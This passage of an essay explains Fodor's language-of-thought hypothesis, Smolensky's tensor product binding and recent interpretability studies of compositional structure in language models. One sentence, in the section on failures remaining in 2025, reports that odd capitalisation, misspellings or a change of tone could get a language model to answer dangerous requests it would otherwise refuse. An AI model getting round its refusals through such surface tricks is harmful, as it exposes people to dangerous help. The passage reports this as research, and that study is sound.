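A painting of a pink square lacks the first property, because the same patch of paint shows both colour and shape. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues don't treat any one property as decisive, and they accept that other kinds of representation may have some of the six. They predict that the six tend to occur together, so finding two makes a third more likely. This is easier to test than Fodor's original claim but harder to refute, since it isn't clear how many properties a system could lack before it stopped counting as language-like.

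Some of their best evidence comes from memory for objects. In one experiment, people who had seen a picture of a book could forget its colour but remember whether it was open or closed, or the reverse. In others, people remembered a feature correctly but assigned it to the wrong object. These errors suggest that the mind stores an object and its features as separate items and has to bind them together. Similar effects appear even when people have to repeat words during the task, which makes it hard to describe the objects to themselves. This is good evidence for the first two properties but weaker evidence for a sentence-like code, because a mind that kept colours and shapes in separate picture-like stores might make the same mistakes.

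Kurdi and Dunham (2021) tested for logical structure in implicit attitudes, which people don't report directly. Participants read that if they saw a green circle, they could conclude that a man called Ibbonif was trustworthy, and if they saw a purple pentagon, that he was malicious. Then one of the shapes appeared. On a test of implicit attitudes, participants' reactions to Ibbonif depended on which shape they had seen. Mere association would have left him neutral, since he had appeared with one good word and one bad one. In another version, participants read only that a purple pentagon would mean Ibbonif was malicious, and never saw a shape. They formed no attitude to him, although his name had appeared next to "malicious".

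Quilty-Dunn and colleagues infer from the experiment that even quick, unreflective attitudes depend on structured thoughts that contain something like an "if". The result counts against the view that these attitudes are purely associative. But the participants were reading English and may have reasoned in English before any attitude formed, so the experiment can't show that the code is separate from natural language.

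### Bad reasoners and animals

Critics have doubted that minds are as orderly as Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued that people break the rules of logic more often than a rule-following machine would. For example, people tend to accept an invalid argument if they like its conclusion.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer with experiments on arguments such as "All birds fly; penguins are birds; so penguins fly." When people are asked only whether the conclusion is believable, they are slower to reject it if it follows from the premises. Apparently they register the logic even when it is irrelevant to the task. So people's mistakes don't show that their thought lacks logical structure, but they do show that such structure doesn't guarantee good reasoning.

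The evidence about animals is thinner. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it would be very odd if an animal could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger than the square. They admitted that this was an empirical question and said they were "prepared to bet" on the answer. Researchers can't ask animals or infants what they are thinking, so they must rely on indirect tests, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out.

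In the simplest of these tests, an experimenter hides a treat in one of two cups and shows the animal that one is empty. Many animals then choose the other. They could be making the inference "A or B; not A; so B", or they could merely be avoiding the empty cup.

A harder version of the two-cup test uses two pairs of cups, with a treat in one cup of each pair. If one cup is empty, its partner must hold a treat, while each cup in the other pair only might. An animal that just avoids the empty cup should pick the certain one a third of the time. Griffin, a grey parrot, picked it on nearly every trial in a modified version of the task. Children of two and a half fail, although they pass the two-cup test. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues attribute this failure to the load on the children's memory, but Susan Carey, who helped design the harder test, doubts that the results show logical symbols in infants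 and animals.

### Thinking in maps

Elisabeth Camp and other philosophers have raised the more damaging objection that sentences are not the only things with reusable parts. A map might have a church symbol north of a bridge symbol. Swapping the two symbols produces another valid map, in which the bridge is north of the church. A creature that thought only in maps would therefore be systematic about where things are, without using mental sentences.

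Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that a representation can have compositional parts without being a language of thought, which is one reason their list is longer. An ordinary map can't express a logical combination such as "either the bridge is closed or the church isn't on this road," though people often have thoughts like that. Logical inference therefore gives Fodor a better argument for sentence-like thought than systematicity does.

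Fodor accepted that people also think in images, and most psychologists now accept several kinds of mental representation. Researchers widely agree, for instance, that rats and other mammals find their way with mental maps. Thinkers may also combine maps with language-like symbols, such as an "or" that joins one map to another. Someone who looks only for sentences in a mind could therefore miss much of what it knows. Beckmann and colleagues found a map in the random-walk taxi model by looking for positions, and their result didn't require the model to have sentences about streets.

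### Beliefs without sentences

You presumably believed that there are no elephants on Jupiter before you read this sentence, yet it seems unlikely that the thought was already written down in your head. Dennett's chess program raises the same problem for machines. It "thought" it should get its queen out early, although nothing in the program explicitly said so.

Fodor replied by narrowing his claim to beliefs that play an actual part in someone's reasoning, so the belief about Jupiter needs no sentence until the question comes up. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". He also distinguished the sentences a mind works on from the rules by which it works on them. Dennett's program had to represent the positions of the pieces, but it never consulted a rule about its queen, so it didn't have to contain one. Fodor and Pylyshyn likewise deny that their theory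 requires explicit rules.

The reply works, but it makes the theory less useful for inspecting a mind. If Fodor is right, a complete transcript of someone's mental sentences would still leave out every habit built into how they think.

### A code that nobody has to read

Even the person thinking in Mentalese can't read it. One old objection to Fodor was that if people need Mentalese to understand English, they must need another language to understand Mentalese, and so on forever. The standard answer is that people don't need to understand Mentalese the way they understand English, because they think in it without seeing or interpreting it, much as a computer runs machine code without translating it into anything else.

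The hypothesis also doesn't imply that anyone else could read the code. Fodor and Pylyshyn insist that the parts of a thought correspond to something physical in the brain, and that these physical parts cause behaviour, so there should be something for a scientist to find. But they allow one relation between symbols to take several physical forms, as long as these function in the same way, and they never suggest that the code will be easy to decipher. It could work even if no one could read it, as the engineer's numbered table of capitals did after she lost the key.

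Fodor's theory therefore supports a demand for inspectable AI only if we also assume that people can find the symbols and translate them correctly. That assumption is about people's tools and skills, and neither systematicity nor the other abilities Fodor set out to explain give us a reason to believe it.

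## Can a neural network hold structured thoughts without built-in symbols?

Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that connectionists must either give up on explaining systematicity or build a language of thought. Smolensky (1990) looked for an alternative in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. He expected a network that merely ran symbolic rules to be as brittle as the symbolic programs it copied, but he also thought that networks without anything like sentence structure would never get beyond simple tasks. His solution was a general method for storing a structure in a network's activations, and a small case is easy to check by hand.

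### Who chases whom

Suppose a network represents cats with the vector (1, 2) and dogs with the vector (3, 1). The simplest way to represent a sentence is to add up the vectors for its words. If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 3), but "dogs chase cats" also becomes (4, 3). Adding a vector for "chase" wouldn't help, because it would change both sums by the same amount.

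*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) includes the examples 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and Lewis Carroll's "I breathe when I sleep" and "I sleep when I breathe". Each pair differs only in how its parts are arranged. Wherever order matters like this, the network needs some form of binding, a record of which filler goes with which role.

Smolensky gives each role a vector as well. Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). To bind a filler to a role, multiply every entry of the filler by every entry of the role. This operation is the tensor product, written ⊗, and it turns two vectors into a grid of numbers, or matrix. Then add the matrices for all the pairs:

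structure = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

In the table below, a slash separates the two rows of each matrix.

| Sentence | Subject ⊗ its role | Object ⊗ its role | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | [1 0 / 2 0] | [0 3 / 0 1] | [1 3 / 2 1] |
| dogs chase cats | [3 0 / 1 0] | [0 1 / 0 2] | [3 1 / 1 2] |

The two sentences now have different representations, although they use the same words and roles. To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", we multiply its matrix by the subject vector (1, 0). The first row gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1, and the second gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for cats. Multiplying by the object vector (0, 1) gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs.

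This works because of how the role vectors relate to each other. Multiplying the whole structure by r₁ gives

f₁(r₁ · r₁) + f₂(r₂ · r₁)

Here r₁ · r₁ is 1 and r₂ · r₁ is 0, so only the first filler survives.

### Roles that overlap

In a real network, the role vectors may well overlap. Suppose the object role is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). "Cats chase dogs" is then [2.8 2.4 / 2.6 0.8], and multiplying it by the subject vector gives (2.8, 2.6). This is cats plus 0.6 times dogs, so the answer includes some of the object as well as the subject.

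The network can remove the leak by multiplying instead by the vector (1, −0.75), whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. The first row becomes 2.8 − 1.8 = 1 and the second 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, so the answer is exactly cats again. Smolensky proved that such a vector exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

That condition limits the number of roles, since a space with N dimensions has room for only N such vectors. With more roles, some leakage is unavoidable. Smolensky estimated the leakage when the role vectors point in random directions and the network retrieves a role's content by multiplying by that role's vector. The expected leak from each other role is proportional to 1/√N. Together, the leaks become as large as the right answer when the structure has about √(π(N − 1)/2) + 1 bindings, which is about 40 for N = 1,000.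 Smolensky considered this estimate very conservative, because leaks in opposite directions partly cancel.

A network of this kind gets less accurate as the structure grows, much as people do with long sentences, rather than running out of a fixed number of slots. Nested sentences need larger representations. In "Ann thinks that cats chase dogs", the whole structure for "cats chase dogs" fills a role in the outer sentence. If role vectors have ten entries, each extra level of nesting makes the representation ten times larger.

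### Hiding the structure from a reader

The matrix [1 3 / 2 1] is easy to read because its first column is the vector for cats and its second is the vector for dogs. A simple change makes it much harder. Write the columns one after the other, as (1, 2, 3, 1), and call the four numbers a, b, c and d. Then replace them with a + c, a − c, b + d and b − d. The two sentences become:

- cats chase dogs: (4, −2, 3, 1)
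- dogs chase cats: (4, 2, 3, −1)

The vector for cats, (1, 2), no longer appears in either list. The first list ends in 3 and 1, the same numbers as the vector for dogs, but only by coincidence, since they are the sum and difference of b and d. Someone who didn't know the recipe would have trouble finding a subject in either list, but no information has been lost. In the first list, half the sum of the first two entries is 1 and half the sum of the last two is 2, which gives back (1, 2), the vector for cats, as the subject of the first sentence.

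McCoy and colleagues write the general form as

W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

where Σ means "add up over all the pairs", W is a fixed set of weights that mixes the numbers, and b is a fixed vector added at the end. They point out that a network can easily undo such a change. Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of its inputs anyway, so training can include the unmixing in weights that the layer needs for its other work. The mixing does have to preserve the information. If W squeezed four numbers into one, different sentences could end up with the same code.

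After the mixing, "cats" is still about as explicit as before, since the network can recover it with one weighted sum, but it is much less inspectable to a person looking at the numbers. Someone who knew W could easily decode the list, but nobody records W during training, and in a large model each vector has thousands of entries. McCoy and colleagues have found structure of this form in trained language models.

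### Parts that are present and parts that are recoverable

In 1990 the philosopher Tim van Gelder drew a distinction that explains what changed when the numbers were mixed. A representation has concatenative compositionality if its parts are physically present in it whenever the whole is. For example, the written sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "John". A representation has functional compositionality if reliable general procedures can build it from its parts and recover those parts from it, whether or not the parts are present in it.

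The matrix [1 3 / 2 1] is concatenative, because each filler has its own column. Most early networks that handled structured data worked this way. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, read seven letters at a time and had a separate group of units for each position. The list (4, −2, 3, 1) and the version with overlapping roles are only functionally compositional.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's language of thought is concatenative, since they held that the parts of a thought correspond to something physical in the brain. Functional compositionality therefore looks like a way out of their dilemma. A network could have constituents that its operations respond to without containing sentences.

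A network doesn't always have to unpack a code before using it. If it did, one could object that it was just a symbolic machine with an unusual way of storing its symbols. To turn "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats" in the mixed code, a network only has to reverse the signs of the second and fourth entries, so that (4, −2, 3, 1) becomes (4, 2, 3, −1). The same operation swaps the subject and object of any other sentence in this code, and the network never computes the vector for cats or dogs.

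### Chalmers's experiment

In 1990, the philosopher David Chalmers tested whether a network could learn this kind of operation, in an experiment he describes in *Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993). He used five names and five verbs to make 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passive counterparts, such as "Michael is loved by John".

A first network learned to compress sentences. It squeezed three items of 13 numbers each into a single vector of 13 numbers and learned to rebuild the items from it. Because this vector was the same size as one word, the network could take it as an input again and so encode phrases inside sentences. After training, it encoded and decoded all 250 sentences correctly.

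Chalmers then trained a second network to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive. Each code was 13 numbers, and the network was never given the words themselves. He trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs and tested it on the other 50. When the first network decoded the results, all 50 sentences were correct. Another network, trained to turn passive into active, also got every new sentence right.

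A network that had memorised 75 separate pairs would have done no better than chance on the rest, so the second network must have been responding to the structure in the codes. This is good evidence that a network can use the structure in a code without first breaking the code into its parts.

The experiment is weaker evidence that networks become systematic by themselves. The first network, which compressed the sentences, had been trained on all of them, including the 50 that were new to the second. According to *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, Chalmers noted that the first network generalised poorly when he trained it on only a sample. The follow-up attributes this to how he had encoded individual words, and reports perfect generalisation with a different encoding. With 75 of the 125 sentences in the second network's training set, every name had almost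 certainly appeared there as both subject and object, so the experiment didn't test whether a network trained on "John" only as a subject could process it as an object.

### Can a recoverable part be a cause?

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990. On the classical theory, the symbol for John is present in the thought that John loves Mary, so it can help cause whatever the thinker does next. The parts of a tensor product usually aren't present in it. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that absent parts can't cause anything, so they can't explain why a mind is systematic.

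Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, a dissertation on the minds of honeybees, defends this argument against several objections. One objection compares a vector to a recording of a chord on magnetic tape. The recording has only one pattern, but a listener can pick out each note when the tape is played. Tetzlaff answers that the tape contains a pattern that encodes the chord, not the patterns that the single notes would have left if recorded separately. In the air, by contrast, each note's sound wave is present and passes through the others unchanged. If the parts of a vector were present in that way, Tetzlaff argues, the network would just be running a language of thought in an unusual material.

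Tetzlaff also shows mathematically how a Smolensky network can swap the two halves of a structure in one step. One set of weights extracts the left half, another extracts the right, and two more put them back in the opposite places. Multiplying and adding these sets gives a single set of weights that performs the whole swap. The proof has to refer to the extracted halves, but the network never produces them. Tetzlaff concludes that they belong to our explanation of the network and play no causal role in it.

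He is right that the vector (1, 2) is not a cause in the mixed code, since it isn't there, but the subject of the sentence could still make a causal difference. A plane flying north-east has only one motion and no separate northward one, yet its northward speed determines when it will cross a border to the north. That speed is a real property of the plane's single motion. Similarly, "having cats as subject" can be a real property of (4, −2, 3, 1).

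A causal intervention would show this. Adding (2, 2, −1, −1) to the code for "cats chase dogs" gives (6, 0, 2, 0), which is the code for "dogs chase dogs". This changes the subject but not the object, and any later step that depends on the subject will change too. Similar interventions showed that Othello-GPT was using its record of the board.

Terence Horgan and John Tienson had made a related proposal, that a vector's having a certain part could be a cause even if the part itself could not. Tetzlaff objects that vectors with a part in common needn't share any particular physical property, so a machine couldn't detect the part unless it separately represented the fact that the vector has it. But in the worked example, the vectors for all sentences with cats as their subject do share a physical property that a pair of ordinary units could detect: half the sum of the first two entries is always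 1, and half the sum of the last two is always 2.

A result from Smolensky's paper also counts against Fodor and McLaughlin. If every unit in a network just computes a weighted sum, then a network with a column for each filler and a network with the mixed code will give the same output for every input, though they would, for example, respond differently to damage and might learn different things. It would be strange if the parts were causes in only the first network. The equivalence fails in networks with more complicated units, including all modern language models, so the choice of code can matter for them.

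Fodor and McLaughlin also worried that a vector can be split up in endlessly many ways. If (4, 3) is the sum of the vectors for cats and dogs, it is also the sum of (2, 2) and (2, 1), and nothing in the vector itself shows which division is right. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that written sentences have the same problem. Nothing in the string "Jack loves Jill" forbids dividing it into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". Readers divide it at the spaces because of how they process text, and a network's weights likewise determine how it divides a vector. This seems right, and it means that an inspector can't identify the parts of a representation from the activations alone, but must also look at what the rest of the network does with them.

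### Possible or guaranteed

Fodor and McLaughlin also repeated the old complaint that networks permit systematicity without guaranteeing it. They argued that Smolensky could wire up a network that can think "John loves Mary" if and only if it can think "Mary loves John", but he could just as well wire up one that can think "John loves Mary" if and only if it can think about the last of the Mohicans.

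Chalmers thought this was irrelevant. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody takes that as evidence that human systematicity is an accident. He thought connectionists need to show that a certain kind of network is systematic and that normal development reliably produces that kind. He admitted that nobody had yet shown the part about development.

Guarini answers that Smolensky's design isn't neutral. If a network has vectors for Jack, Jill, loving and the roles, and can multiply and add them, then a network that can represent Jack loving Jill can also represent Jill loving Jack. This is a good defence of networks built to use tensor products, but hardly anyone builds language models that way. Their designers choose an architecture and a lot of text, and leave the representations to training.

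The philosophical dispute never really ended. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* accepts that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but argues that their conclusion survives the counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) insisted that Smolensky's solution still didn't work. Meanwhile, people could test what training produces.

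### From "jump" to "jump twice"

The tests follow an idea that *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) traces to the philosopher Gareth Evans. A tiny language with ten names and ten predicates has a hundred possible sentences. One speaker might know what the twenty words mean and how to combine them, while another might have learned each sentence separately. Both would give the same answers. To tell them apart, we can teach each speaker one sentence with a new name and see whether they understand that name with the other nine predicates.

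In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks could combine familiar words in new ways. Their data set, SCAN, pairs simple commands with the actions they call for, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. When they held back a random selection of commands, the best networks got more than 99% of them right. They then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations. A person who knows "walk twice" and "jump" has no trouble with "jump twice", but the networks got only about 1% of the new "jump" commands right. They also did badly on commands that needed longer sequences of actions than any in training.

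These were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, but the later move to transformers did not by itself solve the problem. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that later studies found that even perfectly systematic training data didn't reliably make networks generalise systematically. So Fodor and Pylyshyn had been partly right, since a network trained in the ordinary way could do very well on familiar kinds of example and still have the gaps they had predicted.

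### Practice at combining

Lake and Baroni next tried meta-learning, which changes what a network is trained on. In ordinary training, a network learns one task and is then given new examples of it. In meta-learning, it is trained on a long series of small tasks, each with its own examples to learn from and test questions. It is rewarded for correct answers, so it gets better at learning from examples of that kind.

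In a 2023 study, Lake and Baroni invented languages in which nonsense words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them. Suppose "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles, and "zup" means a yellow circle. Then "zup fep" should mean three yellow circles. They gave a standard transformer the examples together with a new phrase to interpret. The words changed meaning with each new task, so the network couldn't rely on memorised meanings and had to work out the rules from the examples. Its weights stayed fixed during the test.

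Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of task to 25 people, who followed the rules exactly in about 80% of their answers. The network scored almost the same. It also made similar mistakes, such as translating each word into one circle and ignoring the operation, partly because its training had included human-like errors. A separate version trained for SCAN got nearly all the "jump" commands right. But the method failed on outputs longer than those in its training and on new sentence structures.

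The result shows that a standard network can learn to combine familiar parts in new ways without built-in symbols. But the network had help, because the researchers designed thousands of tasks that rewarded exactly this skill and used symbolic rules to generate them all.

Large language models don't go through such a programme, but something similar may happen to them. Writers often introduce a name or a notation and then use it, so a model can predict the next word better if it picks up new terms from context. Russin and colleagues suggest that training on text is therefore a kind of meta-learning. The models' behaviour fits this. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared, and later models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes.

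Griffiths and colleagues also describe failures that remained in 2025. Image generators sometimes gave a property to the wrong object, which is a failure of binding. Odd capitalisation, misspellings or a change of tone could lead a language model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise have refused. A safety rule that depends on spelling is an example of the piecemeal behaviour that Fodor and Pylyshyn warned about, and it matters more for trust than a mistake about "jump twice". People aren't perfectly systematic either and, like language models, tend to accept bad arguments with believable conclusions.

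### What symbols still explain

For decades, the main evidence that human minds use symbols was that people combine ideas freely, produce new sentences and learn rules from a few examples. Griffiths and colleagues argue that this evidence no longer supports the conclusion, because neural networks now do these things too. One of those colleagues, Lake, had helped create the test that networks failed so badly.

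Griffiths and colleagues still see a role for symbols. They use a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses to solve it. For example, we can explain how birds fly by describing the principles of lift, which apply to any wing, or by describing feathers, muscles and bones. Griffiths and colleagues think symbolic systems such as grammar and logic belong to the first kind of explanation, because they describe what a person or a language model has to get right. The procedure that gets it right may be a network that only approximates the rules.

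In support of this, they observe that networks show these abilities only after training on data that came from symbolic systems, including natural language, computer code and mathematics. Explaining why a model makes a verb plural therefore requires mentioning a rule of grammar, whether or not the model contains anything like that rule. But the observation doesn't settle how much symbolic data a learner needs. Children also grow up surrounded by language, and they learn it from a tiny fraction of the words that a large model is trained on.

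The argument removes one reason for believing that a mind contains symbols, but it isn't evidence that there are none. A network might pass all these tests because it has learned to run something very like a symbolic system, or because it does something we can't describe well. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie in between, and they think finding out will require better tests and a closer look at the activations.

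## Do language models develop compositional structure on their own?

Smolensky designed his tensor products by hand, when he thought learning methods were too weak for a network to discover such representations of language. Language models now learn their vectors from huge amounts of text. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether this training produces tensor products without anyone designing them.

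### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

Their method is easiest to follow in a small network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, reads the list and squeezes it into a single vector of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, gets only that vector and writes out the reversed list. Ten trained copies made no mistakes on new lists, so the vector must record which letters were in the list and in what order. To find out how it does so, the researchers follow three steps:

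1. They guess what the roles are. For example, a letter's role might be its position counted from the left.
2. They train a tensor product formula to imitate the encoder, adjusting its vectors for letters and roles, and the weights that mix the numbers, until the output is as close as possible to the encoder's.
3. They remove the encoder, give the decoder the formula's vectors, and count how often it still writes the whole list correctly.

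When the roles recorded positions from both ends of the list, the decoder got at least 99.98% of lists right in every copy. It did nearly as well with positions from the right alone, but badly with positions from the left alone, which makes sense for a network that has to start with the last letter. It did very badly when every letter had the same role, so that the formula ignored order.

A flexible enough formula could imitate almost anything, but tensor products are rigid. If the roles are positions from the left, the vectors have to satisfy

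QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ

because "Q in first place" and "S in second place" cancel out. An arbitrary code has no reason to obey this equation. Having more roles doesn't guarantee success either. Naming each letter's role after its two neighbours gives the formula 729 roles instead of 21, and it did worse in every comparison. As a further check, the researchers trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. A formula that ignored order imitated those networks fairly well.

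### Full stops in seven language models

A language model has a vector for every token in every layer, so there is no single place to look for a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues began with the full stop, the first position at which the model has received the entire sentence. They studied seven open models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, and trained a separate transformer to reconstruct each sentence from the model's representation at the full stop. It made no mistakes on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and it usually reconstructed more than half of the sentences with several clauses word for word.

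The researchers then gave the formula's imitation of the full stop to the reader, which still reconstructed every simple sentence. For complex sentences, roles based on grammar did clearly worse than word positions counted from both ends, even after they retrained the reader to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. A full stop apparently records word order much better than syntax.

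The reader also did better with the imitation than with the model's own vectors. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, it got 96% of complex sentences right from the imitation and 71% from the real vectors. McCoy and colleagues think the real vectors are noisy tensor products and the formula removes the noise. This is plausible, since the reader was trained only on real vectors and must have learned the structure from them. But the "noise" is whatever the formula leaves out, and the language model may be using some of it for other purposes.

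### GPT-OSS in four domains

In the full-stop experiment, a newly trained reader used the vectors, so the language model itself might not have used their structure. The researchers therefore replaced the vectors inside GPT-OSS with ones computed from the formula while it worked on six tasks. It solved short arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, drew conclusions from syllogisms, predicted the output of small Python programs, and turned sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. They replaced the vectors in all 25 layers for every token from the start of the problem onwards, and GPT-OSS wrote its answer from those.

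It lost very little accuracy, at most 2.4 percentage points (in arithmetic). GPT-OSS itself got 76% of the syllogisms right and at least 94% on everything else. In the best formula, each token's vector contains the token itself and all the problem's earlier tokens, in roles that combine two positions. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "poet" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, for use at the object noun". Formulas that put only one token in each vector did worse.

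The researchers had to propose these roles themselves, using what they knew about grammar, logic and code. The experiments took about 3,000 hours of computing on powerful chips.

### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

A tensor product representation is a sum, so researchers can subtract one part and add another. Suppose GPT-OSS reads "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". Researchers subtract the vector for "clever" as the subject's adjective and add the vector for "clever" as the object's adjective, at every position where the formula predicts that the word contributes to the representation. GPT-OSS then behaves as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

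McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, which worked 90.3% of the time on average. When they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, the answer changed from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. In the present-tense task, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98% of the time. Moving a relative clause, which could also require a verb to change from singular to plural, worked 96% of the time.

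The edits also showed that information about a word's identity is fairly local, while information about its place in the structure is spread over much of the sentence. Editing the vector at a word was nearly enough to replace it with another word. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the later positions.

Perhaps the edits only shifted words along the line without affecting the grammar. To check, the researchers used pairs of sentences like these:

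- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, giving "popular" to the librarian moves the word from fifth place to eighth. In the first, it moves from a phrase attached to the subject to the object, and in the second, it moves from the object to a phrase attached to the object. If only position mattered, the edit for one sentence would work on the other. Matching edits worked at least 94% of the time. Swapped edits almost always failed in sentences with phrases like "behind the tutor", but they worked up to 61% of the time in some sentences with relative clauses. So GPT-OSS represents grammatical roles, though in harder sentences they are partly mixed up with word order.

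### Pairs the formula has never seen

A network could pass all these tests with a separate, unrelated vector for every filler-role pair, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised this arrangement, in which John-as-lover has nothing in common with John-as-beloved. McCoy and colleagues built an artificial network of this kind, and their formula imitated it almost perfectly. A good imitation therefore doesn't by itself show that roles and fillers are independent.

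So they hid some pairs from the formula during its training. For example, "scientist" might appear in many training sentences but never as the subject, and the formula would then have to produce the vector for a sentence with a scientist as its subject. This failed completely for the artificial network, as it should, because its known pairs contain no information about the unknown ones. It usually worked for real networks. With five unseen pairs, randomly guessing which filler went where would be right once in 5! = 120 attempts. In three of the language models, the formula was right 86% to 90% of the time.

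This success depended on a training penalty for using more dimensions than the formula needed. Without the penalty, the formula scored zero on the same three models because it had enough dimensions to memorise each pair separately. The result still holds because, although the penalty pushes the formula towards a systematic solution, that solution would predict the wrong vectors if the language model's own vectors weren't systematic.

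With two unseen pairs, the formula scored between 94% and 100% on five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, but on arithmetic it scored 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers withheld pairs only from the formula, and the language models had presumably seen most of them in training, so the result doesn't show that a model could handle a word in a new role. In a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic vectors only for combinations it has been trained on. If so, a model could have compositional representations and still show the gaps in ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought such representations would prevent.

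### Variables for arbitrary words

The formula describes the vectors but not how a network produces or uses them. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) traced one such process in Llama 3 70B. They gave the model two examples of a pattern and the start of a third, such as "lamp river lamp", "stone violin stone", "cloud pepper". The answer is "cloud", because the pattern is ABA. In other prompts the pattern was ABB. The words were random, so their meanings gave no clue to the answer, and the model still got 95% right.

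Three kinds of attention head do most of the work:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, connect the last word of each example to the earlier word that matches it. They pass on where the match was rather than which word it was, so their output means something like "A", whatever word A happens to be.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, read these variables at the ends of the earlier examples and predict that A comes next.
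- Retrieval heads, in late layers, find the word that currently fills A and send "cloud" to the output.

To test this account, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts like "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". The final "lamp" plays role A in the first and role B in the second. When they copied a symbol abstraction head's output at that word from one prompt into the other, the model shifted towards the answer that fit the source prompt's pattern. The word was the same in both prompts, so the copied information must have concerned its role. When the researchers switched off the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. They had to switch off almost all the unimportant heads in the same layers to do the same damage.

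In 1999, Marcus and colleagues used ABA and ABB patterns to argue that seven-month-old infants process symbols. Yang and colleagues conclude that Fodor and Pylyshyn may have been right that abstract thought needs symbols, but that Marcus was wrong to think designers have to build them in. Their evidence that abstract thought needs symbols is weak, since two three-word patterns are a very small part of abstract thought. The variables also weren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about the particular words. This might help explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

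### Following a chain of variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, watched a mechanism of this sort develop. They trained a small transformer on 17-line programs made of assignments such as

k = 2
j = k
w = j

followed by a request for the value of one variable. To find w, the model has to go from w to j, from j to k, and from k to 2. The programs had chains of up to four steps, along with other chains that led nowhere useful.

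At first the model learned only that the answer is a number, and it got about 12% right. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% because it had learned that the answer is often the number on the first or second line. Much later its accuracy rose again, eventually to more than 99.9%. By then, attention heads were passing the value from line to line along the chain, and one head handled both the second and third steps. The researchers found separate parts of the residual stream for numbers and for variable names. Swapping just the number part between two programs changed the answer as expected 92% of the time, and swapping just the name part did so 87% of the time.

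The trained model kept the old shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the model still mostly took it directly from there, and it used the general method only when the shortcut would have given the wrong answer. A model with almost perfect accuracy can therefore contain both a general method and a shortcut, and anyone who finds only one of them may wrongly assume that it explains all of the model's behavior.

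Large language models trained on ordinary text have their own way of binding attributes to entities, which Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt described in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2024). When a model reads that Alice is friendly and Bob is tall, it adds one vector, a binding identifier, to its representations of "Alice" and "friendly", and a different one to those of "Bob" and "tall". To answer a question about Bob, it finds the attribute with Bob's identifier. Simple addition failed for "cats chase dogs" because all the words had to share one vector, but it can keep these pairs apart because a transformer has a separate vector for each word. According to Wu and colleagues, Feng and Steinhardt found these identifiers in every sufficiently large model of the two families they studied, and could transplant them from one task to another.

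### What the training data has to supply

Wu's model developed variables alongside a shortcut, which raises the question of what makes a network learn one rather than the other. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns, varying both the data and the network design.

They measured this by intervening on the network's activations. They computed the average activation, across many prompts, at the last word of an ABA example and of an ABB example. In a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the first average and added the second without changing any words. The flip rate is the share of prompts, of either pattern, in which the network switched to the answer for the opposite pattern. A high rate means the network uses an abstract record of the roles.

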